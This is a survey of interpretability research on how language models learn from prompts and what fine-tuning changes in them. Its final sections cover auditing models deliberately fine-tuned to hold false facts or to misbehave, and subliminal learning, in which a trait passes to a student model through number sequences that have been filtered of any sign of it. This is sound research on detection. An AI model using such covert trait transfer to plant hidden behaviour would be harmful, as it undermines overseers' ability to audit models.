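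They found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, may help the ability to last. A simplified model in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) gives almost the opposite result. Without regularisation, in-context learning never fades in that model, because the attention weight that supports it keeps growing. With a penalty on that weight alone, the ability fades once the network has memorised the data well enough, because few errors then remain to push the weight up and the penalty shrinks it.

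The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on which parts of the network the penalty affects most. Singh and colleagues' penalty may have slowed memorisation more than it weakened attention. But it is hard to tell how a penalty affects each circuit in a full transformer.

In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyzed a different simplified model, in which a gate selects between an in-context predictor and an in-weights one. They derived conditions on the data under which in-context learning appears and later disappears. A transformer trained on similar data behaved as the model predicted. The researchers could also bring out either kind of learning in a large language model by fine-tuning it on various collections of prompts.

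In-context learning does not necessarily fade during ordinary pretraining. The synthetic tasks have a fixed set of classes, so a network can eventually store every label, whereas new names keep appearing in text. In Olsson and colleagues' language models, the in-context learning score stayed roughly constant after its early jump.

### Two strategies that compete and share parts

It is odd that in-context learning appears at all if in-weights learning eventually dominates. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using a two-layer transformer without MLP layers, trained on 12,800 character classes with fixed labels. Every training sequence had two labelled characters, one of them from the query's class.

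Researchers swapped labels to test whether a network was learning from the prompt or relying on its weights. Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and character Y always had 25. A test prompt pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, then asks for X's label. A network that learns from the prompt answers 25, and one that relies on its weights answers 24. The network mostly answered from the prompt early in training and from its weights later.

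The later strategy still needed the context. When the correct label was missing from the prompt, the network scored barely above chance. When the label was present but attached to the wrong character, the network still copied it to the output. Singh and colleagues call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning. The weights store which label belongs to the query, and the second layer retrieves that label from the prompt.

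Both strategies use the same second-layer heads, but the first-layer heads switch from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. To check this, Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints. Except during the initial plateau, the checkpoints behaved almost exactly as before, including those from the period when the network still learned from context. When they instead froze the first layer partway through training, the network's behaviour stopped changing.

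The shared layer also helps in-context learning get started. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had finished training on the ordinary data. That layer might have carried traces of an earlier in-context phase, so a further test used second layers from networks trained only on data that in-context learning could not solve. These layers helped too, but only if taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training. Later ones had become too specialised. Once a network had fully learned the in-weights strategy, switching to data that allowed both strategies did not bring in-context learning back.

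In-context learning therefore appears first because it is quicker to learn and because the slower in-weights strategy is building a layer that it can use. It fades later because the two strategies need different first layers and the in-weights strategy reaches a lower loss. Singh and colleagues reasoned that in-context learning should persist if it could do the task as well as the in-weights strategy. One disadvantage was that the context showed a different drawing of the query character, which made matching harder. When they used the identical drawing, in-context learning did not fade. It also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer transformer with MLP layers, though this evidence is weaker because the ability had only partly faded in the comparison run.

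### From induction heads to function-vector heads

A model often can't answer a few-shot prompt just by copying from it. For example, the right answer to "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" is "late", which isn't in the prompt. Some attention heads produce function vectors, which encode the task that the examples demonstrate. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares these heads with induction heads in 12 open language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

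They gave every attention head an induction score and a function-vector score. The induction score is the share of attention the head gives to the right position when a random sequence repeats. To get the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a few-shot prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same task and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

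The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But in most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90% of all heads. Removing the top induction heads could therefore also remove some function-vector heads, and earlier experiments had not accounted for this.

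Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, few-shot accuracy fell no more than when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

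In models with more than 345 million parameters, however, removing induction heads affected Olsson and colleagues' score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Induction heads help a model predict text that repeats earlier patterns, while few-shot tasks depend mainly on function-vector heads, at least in models up to 7 billion parameters.

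Induction heads form much earlier in training than function-vector heads, and many function-vector heads start out as induction heads. In these heads, the induction score rises first, then falls as the function-vector score grows. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the other direction. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn, and that this mechanism then replaces induction because it works better for few-shot tasks. But the same order could arise if function vectors take longer to learn and form in heads that already attend to useful positions. Researchers could help decide between these explanations by clamping the heads during training so that they can't perform induction, then checking whether function vectors still form.

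## What a model computes when it learns from a prompt

Examples in a prompt can help a language model in two ways. In task recognition, the model uses them to identify which task to perform, out of those it already knows. In task learning, it works out a new rule from them. Task recognition is enough to complete a prompt such as "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", because pretraining text contains many antonyms. If a prompt pairs made-up words with numbers under an invented rule, the model has to learn the rule from the examples.

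### Telling recognition from learning

One test replaces the answers in the prompt's examples with random ones. A model that has to learn the rule from the examples should then fail, but one that only has to recognise the task can still use the questions, the format and the range of possible answers. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Min and colleagues in which random answers often caused only a modest drop in accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks.

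Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, shuffled the example answers in prompts for six simple tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English-to-French translation. They tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on questions it could answer after ten intact examples. It got 5.5% of these right with no examples and 39.1% with shuffled ones. It answered the other 61% correctly only when the pairs were correct, but this doesn't show that it learned a new rule from them, because correct pairs can also make a known task easier to recognise. For example, a list of countries with the wrong capitals still reveals the task, while a shuffled list of antonyms may not.

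A harder test is to flip the labels, so that every positive review in the prompt is labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive". A model that only recognizes the usual task will give the usual answer, while one that learns from the pairs will give the opposite answer. Singh and colleagues swapped labels in this way, and their small transformer relied on the labels in the prompt early in training and on those stored in its weights later. A flipped answer from a large language model would still be ambiguous, because the model may already know "say the opposite" as a task.

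Toy models provide a cleaner case because researchers can draw a new random function for each prompt, which the weights cannot have stored. But the network may still have learned during training that every function is linear, in which case it only has to infer the coefficients from the prompt.

### Function vectors

For simple tasks, a model can condense its examples into a single vector. Todd and colleagues built such vectors from a small set $A$ of attention heads, chosen with the shuffled-answer test that Yin and Steinhardt later used to score function-vector heads. For GPT-J, $A$ had ten of the model's 448 heads. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of these heads' average outputs $\bar a_j^t$ at the last token of intact prompts:

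$$v_t = \sum_{j \in A} \bar a_j^t$$

They added $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on the six tasks.

| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
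| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After text of the form *The word "x", means*, GPT-J produced the antonym of x 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. The translation vector sometimes made the model continue the sentence in French, so it had captured more than the one-word task in the examples.

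The effect of a function vector fell sharply when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers, which suggests that later computations have to act on it to perform the task. The vector also contains more than a list of likely answers. The vector for plurals favours plural nouns when converted directly into token probabilities, but a substitute built to match its top 100 tokens scored only 23.3%, compared with 47.0% for the original. For antonyms, the substitute scored 4.8% and the original 48.2%.

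Some vectors can be added and subtracted to produce a vector for a new task. Todd and colleagues took the vectors for three tasks on lists of countries and computed "copy the last item" plus "capital of the first item" minus "copy the first item". The resulting vector made GPT-J name the capital of the last country with 60% accuracy, compared with 32% after ten ordinary examples. The same method failed for translating the last item, with 6% accuracy compared with 45% after ten examples.

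Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) independently found much the same thing in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They gave the model a prompt of examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum", and an arrow, and took the whole residual-stream vector at that arrow. They then substituted this vector at the same layer in a second run, whose prompt contained only the real query and an arrow. Because the first run used a dummy query, the vector could not contain the answer to the real one. Across 18 tasks and several open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the second run kept 80 to 90% of the full prompt's accuracy. Without examples or the vector, accuracy was 10 to 20%.

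They also tested vectors for tasks that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. When the examples showed the model how to pick the last item of a list, inserting the vector for "pick the first item" made it pick the first item 78% of the time. In two other conflicts, the model did the inserted task 77% and 95% of the time. The vector can therefore override the examples, at least for simple tasks like these with one-token answers.

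Later work partly extends these results. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that the two methods seem to extract similar representations, but that attempts to get function vectors to work on Gemma 3 models without examples failed. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identifies the relevant heads from task-specific deviations in their outputs, using one run per prompt and no shuffled prompts. How the heads produce the vector is less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the prompt's examples.

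Function vectors are the best evidence here about language models, because when researchers changed the vector, the models' behaviour changed with it. But the models had probably already learned all of these tasks in pretraining, so the experiments explain how a prompt selects a known task much better than how a model learns a new one.

### Gradient descent in one attention layer

Researchers can use regression to study learning from a prompt because each prompt can contain a new rule. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed that an attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent on the examples in its input. The step changes the coefficients of a small linear model that exists only implicitly in the activations, while the transformer's own weights stay fixed.

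Suppose the prompt has inputs $x_i$ with outputs $y_i$, and a linear model predicts $w \cdot x$. Its squared loss and gradient are

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \nabla L(w) = \sum_i (w\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

At $w=0$ the gradient is $-\sum_i y_i x_i$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore gives $w_1 = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the new prediction for a query $x$ is

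$$w_1 \cdot x = \sum_i (\eta y_i)\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

Linear attention leaves out the softmax, the operation that makes the attention weights sum to one. A linear head multiplies each value by the dot product of its key and the query, then adds up the results. If the keys are the inputs $x_i$, the query is $x$ and the values are $\eta y_i$, the head computes exactly the sum above.

With two examples, a query of (1, 1) and $\eta = 0.5$, the numbers are:

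| Input $x_i$ | Output $y_i$ | Descent: change in $w$ | Attention: value $\eta y_i$ | Attention: match $x_i \cdot x$ | Attention: value × match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, −0.5) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Total | | (1, −0.5) | | | 0.5 |

The descent step gives $w_1 = (1, -0.5)$, which predicts $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ for the query, the same as attention. The weights that fit both examples exactly are (2, −1), which predict 1, so one step covers half the distance. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples instead of adding it up. With two examples, their learning rate for the same step would be 1.)

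This shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not produce them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems, with a new linear function in every prompt. Apart from a rescaling, the trained weights matched the construction. The layer and gradient descent both did badly on inputs larger than any in training, and their errors matched.

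The match with gradient descent became less close as the models became more realistic. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, and behaved like a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. With softmax attention, the agreement was still good but worse than with linear attention. A softmax head returns a weighted average of its values, so its output does not always double when the query doubles, as a linear model's would.

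The construction also needs each input and its output in the same token. When von Oswald and colleagues put them in separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one step of gradient descent rather than two. Its first layer seemed mainly to copy neighbouring tokens together, much like the previous-token step in the induction circuit.

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) examines how what a transformer can implement differs from what training finds. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the earlier paper proves that the best weights for the regression task implement one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which takes steps of different sizes in different directions. This result identifies the target of training in a simplified network, but a language model trained on ordinary text has a different target.

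### Context as a weight change

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, offer a result that needs no linear attention and no regression. They consider an attention layer followed by an MLP layer whose first weight matrix is $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for a query without the context, and $g$ the output with it. Leaving out the residual connection, the context has the same effect as adding this matrix to $W$:

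$$\Delta W = \frac{W(g-a)\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}$$

This follows because $a^{\top}a = \|a\|^2$, so $(W+\Delta W)a = Wa + W(g-a) = Wg$, which is what the MLP would have computed from the full prompt. $\Delta W$ has rank one, so all its columns are multiples of a single vector.

For example, let $a = (1,0)$ and $g = (1,1)$, with

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

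Then $Wg = (3,3)$ and $(W+\Delta W)a = (3,3)$. But if another query has an attention output of $(0,1)$ without the context, this $\Delta W$ has no effect on it, so a new matrix has to be calculated from the formula. Fine-tuning instead makes one change to the weights that applies to every query.

Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the identity to every position, to later layers and to the standard form of layer normalisation. They tested it on regression and left language models to future work.

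The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, so it does not show that a model runs an optimiser. It also holds when recurrent layers replace attention. Dherin and colleagues state that the model never computes $\Delta W$; its output on the full prompt is the same as the calculation with $\Delta W$ would give.

Dherin and colleagues also write the changes from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but any sequence of changes can be written this way. If a number goes from 2 to 5, that is a descent step with learning rate 1 on the loss $-3w$, whatever caused the change. They acknowledge this and rely more on an experiment, in which they fine-tuned the MLP weights of a transformer trained on regression, using the same examples that it could see in a prompt. The implicit weight changes from the prompt and the real ones from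 fine-tuning pointed in similar directions and reduced the test loss in similar ways. This is evidence of useful learning in that network, which the identity alone does not provide.

### Tests of a pretrained model

Dai and colleagues argued that pretrained GPT-style models also learn in context by a kind of implicit fine-tuning. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) warns that an early version of the analogy, based on linear attention, is "only limited to mathematical equivalence".

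Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) made a more direct comparison in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They point out that the regression studies trained networks specifically to learn from examples, whereas a language model acquires this ability while predicting ordinary text. In LLaMA-7B, an open language model, in-context learning and gradient descent differed in their sensitivity to the order of the examples and in how they changed the model's output probabilities. They conclude that the equivalence of the two remains an open hypothesis.

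These results are evidence against the claim that a prompt acts like ordinary fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence against the idea that some layers perform something like a gradient descent step on a small internal model, because such a step doesn't have to affect the whole model's behavior the way fine-tuning does.

### Bayesian inference over tasks

In 2021, Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. The model treats the task as a hidden variable and infers it from the examples, as it might infer an author's profession from a text. Xie and colleagues' argument is theoretical and represents pretraining text with hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state generates the words. For any task, Bayes' rule gives

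$$P(\text{task} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{task}) \prod_i P(\text{example}_i \mid \text{task})$$

as long as the examples are independent of one another once the task is known.

Suppose a prompt shows film reviews with labels. The labels match the reviews' sentiment 90% of the time under the usual task and 10% of the time under a flipped task. Suppose also that pretraining has led the model to assign a probability of 95% to the usual task and 5% to the flipped one. Each example whose label contradicts the review's sentiment then multiplies the odds of the flipped task by nine.

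| Flipped examples in the prompt | Probability of the flipped task | Probability of a flipped answer to the next review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14% |
| 1 | 32% | 36% |
| 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 3 | 97% | 88% |

The last column averages over both tasks. After two flipped examples, for instance, it is $0.81 \times 0.9 + 0.19 \times 0.1 = 0.75$.

This could also explain why random labels do little harm. Correct and flipped labels cancel out, so a prompt with equal numbers of each leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the model still gives the usual answer 86% of the time. Even so, the prompt shows the model which labels to use.

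Under the Bayesian account, a model can never infer a task to which it initially gave zero probability, however many examples the prompt contains. If it gives probability only to a fixed list of tasks, it can only recognize which of them fits the prompt. A model that spreads its probability over a continuous range, such as all possible coefficients of a linear function, can infer a function that never appeared in its training, so the account covers learning as well as recognition.

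D'Angelo and colleagues tested this in small transformers. They generated each sequence from its own random table of probabilities for the next token given the last few. If $\alpha$ is a constant set by how the tables are drawn, the best possible prediction for a token $m$ is

$$P(m) = \frac{\alpha + N(m)}{\sum_j \left(\alpha + N(j)\right)}$$

where $N(m)$ counts how often $m$ has followed the current context so far. With three possible tokens, $\alpha = 1$ and counts of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 57%, 29% and 14%. Counting alone would give 75%, 25% and 0%. The trained transformers matched the Bayesian prediction when every sequence opened with a fixed marker. Attention to the marker adds the constant $\alpha$, and attention to earlier matches adds the counts.

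However, trained models are not always Bayesian. Rød and colleagues cite work by Raventós and colleagues in which the diversity of the training tasks affected what kind of in-context learner emerged. These included a non-Bayesian learner for regression.

### When earlier examples interfere

If a prompt changes task halfway through, the earlier examples can become misleading. Rød and colleagues studied this with small transformers that had learned linear and quadratic functions of two inputs from training sequences that never mixed the two types of function. The test prompts gave up to 20 examples of a linear function, then up to 20 of a quadratic one, and ended with a quadratic query.

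More linear examples generally increased the error, and more quadratic ones reduced it, though each additional one helped less. The model trained on linear functions first and quadratic ones afterwards recovered fastest, but it had become noticeably worse at linear functions and did poorly when the prompts switched from quadratic to linear. The model trained on both in random order recovered least, and after many linear examples, further quadratic ones barely helped it.

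The one exception was that, with very few quadratic examples, a small number of linear ones reduced the error, perhaps by pushing the model towards smaller coefficients.

Rød and colleagues say that their numbers do not carry over directly to large language models, but they cite a related result by Coleman and colleagues for the chat model Vicuna-13B. The model answered every question correctly when each story had its own prompt, and its accuracy fell to about 75% when one prompt contained eight stories. Summarising the earlier stories did not prevent the decline, but deleting old ones could keep accuracy stable.

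The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts would both predict some interference, so finding it does not help decide between them. If every training prompt had a single task, a Bayesian model has no reason to discount old examples, and in the film-review illustration three normal labels would cancel three flipped ones. A gradient step also adds up all the examples, old and new.

### Where the accounts agree and differ

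The accounts partly describe different things. Bayesian inference specifies what a model should predict, while gradient descent and induction heads are ways of computing a prediction. In D'Angelo and colleagues' transformers, a circuit of attention heads produces a Bayesian answer. A function vector could carry the result of an inference about the task, however the model computed it.

Gradient descent and Bayesian inference can also give the same prediction. In the regression example, suppose each coefficient comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outputs contain noise of variance 1. The Bayesian estimate of the coefficients is then (1, −0.5), and the prediction for the query is again 0.5. If the prompt repeats both examples, the Bayesian prediction rises to 0.67, while one descent step of the same size now predicts 1. Several algorithms may closely match a model's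 predictions on a few problems, so researchers need prompts on which the algorithms' predictions differ.

Rød and colleagues cite several studies in which the order of examples had a large effect on a language model's accuracy, sometimes larger than the choice of examples. This is a difficulty for the simplest version of each account, because rearranging the examples changes neither a product of probabilities nor a sum of gradients. A description of how language models learn from prompts has to include each example's position, which the formulas for regression and film reviews leave out.

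## What supervised fine-tuning changes

A pretrained language model may continue a question with more questions, since ordinary text often does. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it further on prompts $x_i$ paired with responses $y_i$ that developers have chosen. The loss is the next-token loss from pretraining, but it usually counts only the tokens of the response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

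Supervised fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that as few as 1,000 well-chosen examples can teach a pretrained model to follow instructions. So little training seems unlikely to build many new mechanisms, and much of the research is about how far fine-tuning just redirects existing ones.

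### Low-rank updates

Fine-tuning can change every weight, but developers often use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to $W$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank of the update and $\alpha$ sets its scale. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, $A$ has 8 rows of 4,096 numbers and $B$ has 4,096 rows of 8, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many. $B$ usually starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

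$A$ computes eight numbers from an input vector, and $B$ uses them to mix eight output vectors. The update therefore responds to only eight directions in the input and changes the output along only eight directions. An input perpendicular to all eight input directions gets the same result from this matrix as before. A low-rank change can still change the model's behaviour a lot, because later layers can amplify it and a model has many matrices to update.

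### Reuse or new construction

Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with a helpful token 90% of the time and with a refusal token 10% of the time. Raising the logit of the refusal token by 4.4 swaps the two probabilities. The model has to recognise harmful requests to make this change only for them, but pretraining may already have formed the features it needs.

Early studies found that fine-tuning mostly strengthens mechanisms the model already has. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of what a prompt has said about each of several things. For example, a prompt may list which object is in which box and then ask what one of the boxes contains. Fine-tuning on arithmetic problems greatly improved this ability. The researchers concluded that it had strengthened the original model's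 mechanism without fundamentally changing it.

Jain and colleagues came to a similar view at about the same time. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jain's team used pruning and probes on synthetic tasks and argued that fine-tuning adds a lightweight "wrapper" around pretrained abilities. If so, an ability that seems to have disappeared after fine-tuning may still be intact. The same paper describes a result from Xu Wang and colleagues that fits this view less well. They followed circuits through fine-tuning on mathematical tasks and found that the components stayed largely the same but the connections between them changed.

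Fine-tuning can only reuse mechanisms that the model already has. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) considers tasks that a model does badly before fine-tuning. It reports that the neurons that seem most important for a new task before fine-tuning differ drastically from those that govern the fine-tuned model. Methods that first locate the important weights and then train only those may therefore freeze weights that the model needs for the new skill.

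Their alternative is to fine-tune briefly on 1% of the data, at 1% of the usual learning rate, and extrapolate from the direction the weights move. Choosing neurons this way led to better fine-tuning of Mistral-7B, an open model, than existing selection methods did. Even when the neurons change, the algorithm may not be new, because different components can take over the same algorithm, as they sometimes do in pretraining.

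### Similar activations, different features

Researchers can compare a model before and after fine-tuning by running both versions on the same text, an approach called model diffing. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B on one task each. Gemma 3 1B is an open model that had already been instruction-tuned. He compared each copy's residual stream with the original's, first directly and then through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. The table shows the cosine similarities at layer 22 of 26, on test examples from the task each copy was trained on.

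| Fine-tuning task | Training examples | Raw activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Both columns can be right because activation vectors share a large constant part, which the autoencoder subtracts before it computes features. For example, suppose an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity is 0.99. After subtracting a constant (10, 0, 0), the remainders are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a similarity of zero. A similarity of 0.96 also leaves a substantial difference. If two vectors of equal length have that similarity, the difference between them is 28% as long as either one.

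The features also depend on thresholds, so a small shift can turn one on or off. A random shift of the same size might have the same effect, so the low feature similarity alone does not show that fine-tuning rewrote particular concepts. The autoencoder may also fit the fine-tuned model less well than the original.

Of the flipped features Chopra examined at layer 22, four of ten were for computer code after training on sentence pairs, and five of twenty after training on mathematics. Neither task involves code, but these samples are small. He also suggests that safety training is unusual because it flipped 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while no other task flipped more in the earlier layer than in the later one. But he took ten features for each direction of change that stood out statistically, so these counts only show that three directions stood out at layer 7 and one at layer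 22.

### The largest changes and the important ones

Fine-tuning tends to change the last layers most. Zhao and colleagues compared pretrained and fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, the two versions' representations were nearly the same up to layer 56 and then diverged sharply. The weights also changed most in the last layers.

Zhao and colleagues got better results from training the middle layers than the last ones. When they applied LoRA only to intermediate layers, accuracy on a school mathematics test was 37.5%, compared with 28% for LoRA on every layer. Training only the top or bottom fifth of the layers worked worse. They suggest that new information overwrites existing features in the top layers but combines with earlier knowledge in the middle ones.

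Li and colleagues tested the link between change and importance more directly. They fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, using two datasets for each task. They identified the important parts of each fine-tuned model with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of activation patching on each connection. The top 400 connections preserved at least 90% of performance. Actually patching the selected components hurt performance much more than patching random ones, so the estimates did identify components that mattered.

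The important components were concentrated in a few layers, and these were often not the layers whose attention patterns or representations had changed most. This fits the idea of reuse, since a component that pretraining has already made useful can be essential to the fine-tuned model without changing much. But the comparison does not identify which changes caused the improvement. To find those, researchers would have to restore the original weights one part at a time and see when the new skill disappears.

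Li and colleagues found that training on one task hurt performance on a different kind of task more when the two tasks relied on many of the same components. Freezing the shared components during training recovered part of the lost performance.

Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, found another case of small changes with large effects. In medical versions of three families of open models, nearly the same neurons were active as in the models they were fine-tuned from. Fine-tuning mostly amplified existing directions in the attention heads and added new ones in the MLP layers. Removing the weight changes associated with medical training cut a Llama 3 model's average score on medical tests from 72% to 25%, but a Qwen 2.5 model's only from 80% to 74%. Models evidently depend on their fine-tuning to different degrees, even when the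 overall change looks small.

### When the training objective changes

Ordinary fine-tuning keeps the objective of predicting the next token from the text so far. Masked diffusion models instead learn to fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. They generate text by starting with masked positions and filling them in over several rounds. Developers can turn an existing next-token model into a masked diffusion model by training it further to fill in masked tokens.

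In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared two such models with the models they were trained from. They ranked the connections in each model by estimated importance for a task and kept the top 1,000. In the table, the numbers of shared connections are calculated from the overlap scores they report, and "average layer" is weighted by importance.

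| Task | Models | Connections shared | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something | Qwen2.5 to Dream | About 320 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| | Llama 2 to DiffuLLaMA | About 160 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Give a year later than the one stated | Qwen2.5 to Dream | About 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| | Llama 2 to DiffuLLaMA | About 100 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Combine numbers to reach a target | Qwen2.5 to Dream | About 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
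| | Llama 2 to DiffuLLaMA | About 60 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Fill in a missing phrase | Qwen2.5 to Dream | About 370 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| | Llama 2 to DiffuLLaMA | About 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

The first two tasks depend mainly on the text before the answer, so the old mechanism can still work. On the name task, removing the shared connections reduced accuracy to 28%, while removing the same number of unshared ones left it at 92%. The last two tasks require the model to consider what comes later, and the important computation for them moved to much earlier layers. On the number task, disabling structures in these early layers hurt performance more than disabling random or late ones. Dream also solved 48% of the number problems, compared with 24% for the original model.

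The overlap scores are less consistent than the change in depth. Dream kept more of the original connections for filling in phrases than for naming people, even though the phrase task shifted much further in depth. Kong and colleagues also analysed only prompts that both models in a pair answered correctly, which was about a fifth of the number problems. The conversion changed the training data and the way the model generates text as well as the objective, so the shift cannot be attributed to any one of them.

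### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers often test methods for finding faults on "model organisms", which are models fine-tuned on a narrow dataset to have a known fault. Examples include models trained to believe false facts and models that misbehave broadly after training on bad advice. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that these models can be unrealistically easy to diagnose.

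They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five positions:

$$\bar\delta_j = \text{mean}\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\right)$$

At these positions a model has processed almost no text, and averaging over many texts cancels most of what depends on the particular words. This leaves a constant shift, which can carry information even when it is small compared with the activations.

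The researchers interpreted the shift in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a token, and recorded which tokens the model produced. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "investments". Second, they added the shift to the fine-tuned model's activations as a steering vector. When they did this to a model trained to love cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cats.

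To measure how useful these traces were, the researchers gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained to do. The models were fine-tuned from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. With the traces and five test prompts, GPT-5 identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. Without the traces, it identified the aim for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

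Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always making text about baking more likely. When they replaced the part of the activations along the shift with the original model's values, the loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested, and the loss on ordinary text fell in two. In the third, replacing activations along other directions had a similar effect on that loss, so the result is hard to interpret.

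Adding ordinary text to the training data weakened the traces left by narrow fine-tuning. One ordinary document for every ten narrow ones was enough to weaken them clearly, and with equal amounts GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the aim of the fine-tuning. The models, especially the Llama model, also learned the intended false facts less well when ordinary text was added. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no detectable trace.

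A method that finds the fault in a narrowly trained model may therefore be detecting the overfitting, and it could fail on a model that acquired the same fault through varied training. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible while keeping the intended behaviour. Their result gives reason to doubt that the internals of narrowly trained models are typical, but it does not undermine what earlier studies reported about how these models behave.

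### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Unlike in the examples so far, a model can learn a behaviour from training data that isn't visibly about it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In the main experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. The effect also occurred with code and written reasoning, but mainly when teacher and student started from the same weights.

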